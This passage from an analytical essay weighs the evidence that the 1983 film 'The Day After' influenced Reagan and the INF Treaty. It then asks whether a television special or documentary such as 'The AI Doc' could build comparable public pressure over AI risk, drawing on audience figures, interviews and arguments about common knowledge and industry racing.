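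Able Archer is a doubtful cause too, at least in the most dramatic accounts of it. Craig writes that the Soviets were "seconds away from launching World War III," but Vigil (2014), in *Elusive Equality*, a history of the INF Treaty, says only that some Soviet leaders temporarily worried about an attack. According to the Heritage Foundation's *'1983' and 'The Brink' Review*, Gorbachev later recalled knowing nothing of a war alert, though he was already a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body. Reagan, who was visiting Japan and South Korea, was also unaware of the danger. He could have learned about it soon afterwards, which might explain why he called the Soviets paranoid in his diary on 18 November, but he did not mention the exercise in that entry.

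Much of this argument rests on a speech Reagan gave on 16 January 1984. He said the two countries had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms, and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms." Wittner explains the speech without relying on the film. The missile talks had failed and huge demonstrations had shaken Western Europe, so Reagan and Shultz decided they could not leave matters as they stood. Jack Matlock, who wrote most of the speech, recalled that the White House had recruited him some months earlier because "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets." Matlock was probably recruited before Reagan watched the tape.

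It is also unclear how much of a reversal there was. Reagan's tone changed a great deal, but the central bargain of the INF Treaty was one that he had proposed in 1981:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option": no American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets remove theirs |
| March 1983 | Shultz persuades him to offer equal numbers of missiles instead |
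| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the missile talks |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives his conciliatory speech |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader and arms talks resume |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit ends without an agreement |
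| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers a missile treaty separate from SDI |
| 29 May 1987 | Soviet television shows *The Day After* |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

### Protest, missiles and Gorbachev

Wittner thinks the peace movement did the most to bring about the treaty, and he never mentions *The Day After*. He relies heavily on interviews with Reagan's officials, who had no obvious reason to flatter their opponents. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, described the freeze as a political threat that could affect the 1984 election. In 1982 he told officials from several agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days to argue against the freeze.

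The movement also limited what the administration could buy. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles Reagan wanted, and expected him to pursue arms control in return. European governments that had agreed to accept American missiles feared their own voters and pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. The zero option came partly from this pressure. On the night Reagan announced it, a State Department official joked to a leader of the European peace movement that "we got the idea from your banners."

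Some officials supported the zero option because they expected the Soviets to refuse it, which would let the United States deploy its missiles and blame Moscow. But the administration had defended the offer in public for years, so it could not easily withdraw it once Gorbachev was willing to accept. Shultz wrote that a reversal would have been "political dynamite." Gorbachev was also thinking about public opinion. According to notes from a February 1987 Politburo meeting, he described his decision to separate the missile treaty from SDI as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world."

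Wittner's account explains well why Washington made the offer and couldn't back out of it, but not as well why the Soviets rejected the zero option in 1981 and accepted similar terms six years later. Supporters of Reagan's military buildup attribute the change to the American missiles deployed by 1987. In 1981, Reagan was asking the Soviets to give up existing missiles in exchange for American ones that had not yet been deployed. Former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, have denied that American strength forced them to accept. Vigil gives more weight to Gorbachev's new ideas and personal relationships, which led him to stop insisting on nuclear equality and make numerous concessions.

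These explanations are partly compatible, and none of them depends on the film. Protest helped bring about the offer, the deployments gave the Soviets something to trade for, and Gorbachev was willing to make the trade when his predecessors were not.

Reagan's personal horror of nuclear war mattered in arms control. In 1986 he welcomed Gorbachev's proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons, to the dismay of his national security officials. In 1987 he stood by the treaty even though the Conservative Caucus, an activist group, called it "appeasement" and the British and West German governments objected. A president who cared less might have given in. *The Day After* may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody can say by how much, and he would probably have supported the treaty without it.

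The broadcast could also have influenced Reagan through voters. His campaign strategist Richard Wirthlin considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in the 1984 election, and Reagan softened his language that year. But years of protest could explain Wirthlin's concern at least as well as the broadcast. Surveys taken around the broadcast found no new demand for arms control, and if anything, opinion moved slightly toward Reagan.

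### The film on Soviet television

Soviet viewers saw the film, as Harris said in his 2023 talk, but three and a half years after Americans did. Soviet state television broadcast it on 29 May 1987, and the producers had insisted on a faithful translation and no interruptions for commentary. In 1983 a Georgia congressman and 91 co-sponsors had already introduced a resolution calling for efforts to get the film shown to the Soviet public.

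The size of the Soviet audience is uncertain. Bob Swan, a peace activist from Lawrence, put it at 100 million in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Reflections on the 25th anniversary of "The Day After"* (2008). He gave no source, his figure is suspiciously the same as the one usually given for the American audience, and he dated the showing a year too early. Nobody who credits the showing with an effect cites a survey of Soviet viewers like those that researchers conducted in the United States.

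Three months before the Soviet broadcast, Gorbachev had made the offer that broke the deadlock. The film may have made Soviet viewers more favorable to the treaty, but Gorbachev did not need their votes to sign it. The broadcast was more likely a result of better relations between the two governments than a cause of them. A few years earlier, Soviet officials would have been much less likely to show an American network's film about nuclear war uncut on state television.

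## Whether the model carries over to AI

The weak effect of *The Day After* in 1983 doesn't prove that a program about AI would also have a weak effect. Most Americans already supported a freeze when they saw the film, and Reagan already wanted fewer nuclear weapons, so there was little left for it to change. Since 2023, Harris and Raskin have both taken part in two productions that partly match what they asked for, a television special in 2024 and a documentary in 2026.

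### An hour with Oprah Winfrey

ABC, the network that had shown *The Day After*, broadcast *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special* on 12 September 2024. According to ABC's *Oprah Winfrey to Host New Primetime Special* (2024), Harris and Raskin were there to explain the risks of "powerful and superintelligent AI." The other guests were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft; Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI; Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube; and the novelist Marilynne Robinson.

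Winfrey's ABC special was close to Raskin's proposal in that it put the head of a leading lab and two prominent critics of the industry on national television in prime time. But ABC's announcement describes a series of interviews with Winfrey, with no discussion among the guests. Altman therefore did not have to answer Harris, just as Shultz did not have to answer Sagan. With six interviews in a 63-minute slot, each could average about ten minutes at most.

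Some critics objected before the broadcast. Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics* includes a description of it as an "extended sales pitch." The technology writer Anil Dash expected the program to cover an arms race with China and to take its definition of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, from Altman and OpenAI. Dash (2024) also complained that nobody would speak for labor, and ABC's guest list includes no union official.

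A reviewer for Laughing Place, an entertainment site, complained instead of seeing no "visible goal" for regulating AI, even though two of the interviewees, presumably Harris and Raskin, seemed truly frightened of leaving it unregulated. Winfrey ended by telling viewers that "the stakes for all of us could not be higher," as Gallaga reports in *Oprah Meets AI*.

No audience figure for Winfrey's special seems to be public. The audience was probably modest by the standards of 1983, since ABC would have announced a figure anywhere near 100 million. Three days later, ABC drew nearly 7 million viewers to the Emmy Awards, the ceremony's largest audience since 2021, according to ABC News' *Emmy Awards ratings up more than 50 percent, reversing record lows*.

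### The AI Doc

The documentary grew out of Harris and Raskin's podcast. Jonathan Wang, a producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, told the Center for Humane Technology that he had listened to the two men for hundreds of hours during the pandemic. He and Daniel Kwan, one of that film's directors, arranged to meet them. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Harris and Raskin contacted the filmmakers again to ask how much they knew about large language models. Kwan later recommended the recording of *The AI Dilemma* to Ted Tremper, who became another of the documentary's producers.

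The filmmakers hoped to finish in nine months but needed two and a half years. They interviewed more than 40 people on camera, and Tremper spoke to more than a hundred for background. The film follows Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, as he prepares to become a father. He first hears how AI might go wrong, including how it might cause human extinction. His wife tells him to find some hope, so he talks to people who expect great things from AI. Unable to reconcile the two views, he turns to the heads of three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who do not reassure him.

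Raskin said in March 2026 that he and Harris had wanted "a Day After for AI" ever since their talk, and Harris hoped that *The AI Doc* would be it. The two have little in common as films. *The Day After* was a drama about ordinary people in one disaster, followed by a live discussion. *The AI Doc* consists largely of interviews about several possible futures, with paintings and stop-motion animation.

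Focus Features opened *The AI Doc* in 786 American theaters on 27 March 2026. The film took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 over its two-week run, according to The Numbers. At $10 to $15 a ticket, the two-week total represents roughly 85,000 to 127,000 people, or about one for every thousand who watched *The Day After* in a single night. Theaters were never likely to supply an audience as large as that broadcast's. Fortune (2026) reported that *Melania*, a film about the president's wife, took about $7 million in its opening weekend, the best for any documentary in 14 years apart from concert films.

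Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*. Rotten Tomatoes counts 86% of 57 reviews as positive, though Metacritic's weighted average is 65 out of 100.

Streaming gave the film a second chance. The Center for Humane Technology pointed out in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), posted on 15 September, that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film. It asked readers to share the film with five people or host a screening, and hoped to create "massive public pressure" for changes in culture, law and incentives.

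Far fewer people than that watched *The AI Doc* on Netflix in the next two weeks. Netflix (2026) publishes a weekly list of its ten most-watched English-language films, counting views as total hours watched divided by running time. *Shrek* came tenth in the week of 14 September with 2.2 million views, and *Top Gun: Maverick* came tenth the following week with 2.5 million. *The AI Doc* was on neither list, so it had fewer than about 4.7 million views there over the two weeks, and possibly far fewer. Viewers on Amazon, YouTube and Peacock would add to the total.

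These numbers measure the film's reach but not its effect on viewers, which only interviews before and after viewing, like those researchers conducted in 1983, could measure. But the hope for "massive public pressure" depends on a very large audience, and on this evidence the film had not reached one by the end of September.

### Common knowledge and the race

Harris and Raskin want people to watch at the same time. Raskin said the world needs a moment "where all mammals feel the same thing at the same time." Harris explained the reason in terms of common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He gave the example of someone who is worried about AI but whose family only talks about how useful it is for writing software. That person feels alone with the worry and may keep quiet.

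The distinction matters for politics because many people will join a campaign only if they expect others to join. Most people in a town could privately want stricter rules on AI while believing that their neighbors don't. If they all watched a broadcast and knew that the others were watching too, they could act differently even if their opinions stayed the same. This would explain how a film might matter even when surveys find no change in policy views, and it is Harris and Raskin's best argument.

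*The Day After* met the conditions unusually well because people had heard for weeks that everyone else would be watching. Someone who streams *The AI Doc* alone can learn about AI without learning what other people think about it. Kwan mentioned a journalist who had watched it by himself and wished he had somebody to talk to. Test audiences said they were glad to have seen it in a full theater, and Kwan urged people to see it that way. But people who pay to see a documentary about AI are a poor sample of the public, so they mostly learn that other people who buy such tickets are worried too.

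Kwan also said that AI is a rare issue on which the American right and left both want something done. If so, support for action on AI is a little like support for the nuclear freeze in 1983. Another film could win few new supporters, and would mainly show existing supporters and their representatives how many people already agree.

Harris's other argument is about the companies and countries racing to build AI. In October 2026 he said that the race changes once the fear that everyone will lose outgrows "the fear of me losing to you," as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). That shift seems to matter, but it isn't enough on its own. A company that fears disaster more than losing to a rival can still do better by racing if its rivals would carry on without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company values its place in the race at 1 and counts a disaster as a loss of 50, and that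 the race creates a 10% chance of disaster. Ending the race altogether would reduce the company's expected loss by 5. But if only this company left, and that lowered the chance of disaster by just one percentage point, it would reduce its expected loss by 0.5 and give up a place worth 1.

This company lacks confidence that the others would stop too. An agreement with inspections can provide that confidence, whereas a film might at most help get people to negotiate.

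The leaders of the AI companies also seem to need less educating than the public. Tremper contrasted them with the makers of asbestos and leaded gasoline, who hid the harm their products did. He said the AI leaders have publicly stated that AI could be catastrophic, although they have their own reasons for hyping it. Each can read what the others have said, so the danger is already close to common knowledge among them, yet they have kept racing to develop AI.

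### One disaster or many

Kwan compared AI directly with *The Day After* and saw a difficulty. With nuclear weapons, he said, there is "one basic worst case scenario that you could depict." Everyone who sees it can agree to avoid it. AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies." The other objections below come mainly from comparing AI with the evidence on 1983, and the people quoted in them were not writing about the film.

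Harris made a similar point by listing what people might mean by AI: a data center on former farmland, a niece who can't find a job, a report of a model rewriting its own code. Someone who fears the data center may have no interest in the report. The filmmakers responded by building the film around a single family and looking for what the dangers have in common. Wang thought the common factor was the incentives that drive the companies.

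This is a reasonable answer, but it gives the audience little to agree on. Kwan hoped viewers would leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want." Someone who wants to stop a data center and someone who wants international limits on the most powerful models can both accept that and still ask for entirely different laws.

Yet agreement on the worst case mattered less in 1983 than Kwan suggests. The *Viewpoint* panelists agreed on the worst case and still disagreed about the MX missile. A single clear disaster makes for a better film, but agreeing on the disaster does not settle which policy would prevent it.

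### Benefits, and experts who disagree

Nobody wants a nuclear war, but hundreds of millions of people find AI useful, and some hope it will cure their diseases. Wang said the filmmakers had looked for a way to keep the good in AI and filter out the bad, and had concluded that the two were inseparable. A film that only frightened people would therefore leave out the benefits that viewers know from their own experience.

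Harris replies that the benefits and harms are not symmetrical. An attack with a biological weapon could leave the world unable to benefit from new cancer drugs, while the drugs would do nothing to prevent the attack. This is a good argument for dealing with the worst dangers first. But delay also harms patients who would otherwise have lived to receive the drugs, and the argument doesn't establish how much delay is worth accepting. That depends on how likely the dangers are and how much a slower pace would reduce them.

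The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Supporters of deterrence believed that nuclear weapons prevented the kind of war shown in "The Day After", so their horror at the film did not turn them against the arsenal. People who use AI every day could at least as easily be alarmed by a film and change nothing.

People disagree about how likely the dangers of AI are. In 1983 nobody doubted that nuclear weapons worked, and the survivors of Hiroshima could describe the results. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Roher interviewed for *The AI Doc*, told KQED that AI is "overhyped and over promised." Tremper asked everyone he interviewed how the filmmakers could ruin the film. Some warned against a killer-robot movie, while others thought the team would fail if it did not treat the alarm as hype meant to raise money. AI systems have improved a great deal, which makes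 it harder to argue that they don't do what their makers advertise. Bender also doesn't want a future in which people deal with screens instead of each other, and that objection does not depend on how well AI works.

Disagreement among experts is a problem for a film with a message, but less so for a discussion, and it may even be the best reason to hold one. Raskin thinks *The AI Doc* represents both optimists and pessimists at their strongest, and Roher finds different people convincing at different times. But the film's interviews reach the audience through an editor, whereas McNamara and Kissinger could narrow their disagreement over launch on warning because each heard the other's answer.

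### Who would have to act

In 1983 two governments owned almost all the nuclear weapons. American voters could replace the president, and Congress could refuse to pay for missiles. Private companies build the leading AI systems, so voters who want a change must first persuade a government to impose it. No single viewer today has the power Reagan had to change a policy himself. The companies' chief executives come closest, and three of them are in the AI film.

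AI is also harder to control physically, as Harris has said in comparing it with uranium. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes a large industrial plant, which inspectors can visit. They can also count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. A finished AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can make copies. The usual reply is that governments could inspect the enormous data centers full of specialized chips that are still needed to train the most advanced models. Inspections would do little about models that companies have already released for anyone to download.

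Private ownership does give reformers one advantage, though, because a government can order its own companies to test a product before selling it, whereas a missile treaty needed Moscow's consent. A broadcast that led to such a law would be useful even without an agreement between rival countries, although companies would probably object that foreign competitors could ignore the law.

Other recent films focus more on individuals in the industry. Altman thinks a forthcoming film about him looks terrible, according to Sottile (2026) in *Hollywood turns on big tech*. In a report for TIME, *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, Chow (2026) suggests that a run of films about "tech villains" could hurt the industry's plans for AI or backfire on Hollywood. Backfiring would be a problem for the studios, which is different from the worry that frightening films make viewers give up. But films about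 villains are also hard to reconcile with Harris's argument that decent people do dangerous things because they fear falling behind. If the problem is a wicked executive, the obvious remedy is to appoint a better one, but the race would continue.

### An audience in pieces

Viewers in 1983 had a handful of channels. On the night of Winfrey's special, 14.96 million people were watching a football game on Amazon, according to ABC News' *Bills-Dolphins Thursday night game was third most-watched in Amazon Prime Video history*. Streaming accounted for 41% of American television viewing that month.

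Very large audiences still exist, however. TV Technology's *NFL Boosts Broadcast TV, Prime Video Viewing in September* reports that 67.1 million people watched the presidential debate two days before the special, across 17 networks. That was about a fifth of the population, compared with roughly two fifths for *The Day After*. The debate consisted of people talking, and it still drew more viewers than a documentary could hope for.

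The debate suggests that a live discussion carried by many networks would be a better model for Harris and Raskin than a film, and it is closer to what they first proposed. But people would need a reason to tune in. An election gave them one in 2024, and a political fight over *The Day After* gave them one in 1983. Tremper wanted to keep politics out of *The AI Doc*, and the team worked hard to avoid making enemies who would attack the film. This was sensible if the aim was to persuade both parties, but it also meant giving up the publicity that a political fight would have brought.

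### Fear and what to do with it

The White House complained in 1983 that *The Day After* would leave people hopeless, and the household survey by Schofield and Pavelchak partly supported that complaint.

*The AI Doc* carries the same risk. Wang recalled that one journalist who had seen it kept repeating, "It's over, man." Kwan described watching the film as a kind of grieving for the future people had expected. Roher, who spent years on the film, said in the Democracy Now! interview that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned from taking over his life.

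The last part of *The AI Doc* describes ways to get involved, and the Center for Humane Technology's web page for the film offers a discussion guide, a report on laws and design standards, and a campaign called the Human Movement. This is more than ABC gave its viewers in 1983. Some of the campaign's seven principles could become law fairly directly, such as the demand for proof of safety before release, which Harris had already made in 2023. Others are closer to aspirations, such as the principle that AI should not "automate away meaningful work and human dignity."

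Nuclear freeze campaigners had a simpler message than AI campaigners do, because their demand could be stated in one sentence and put on a ballot. Even so, few of their supporters acted on it, and a reading list is unlikely to do better unless people believe that acting would work.

Raskin's answer to the filmmakers was more promising. He said despondency may be "agency with nowhere to go," and that teachers or lawyers who feel powerless individually might do a good deal together. Kwan, Wang and Tremper had already tried this in their own industry. While making the film, they helped start the Creators Coalition on AI and brought together the leaders of Hollywood's unions, who were facing contract negotiations in which, according to Wang, nobody had defined the technology correctly. The coalition had specific people to convene and a specific negotiation to prepare for, and it began before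 the public had seen the film.
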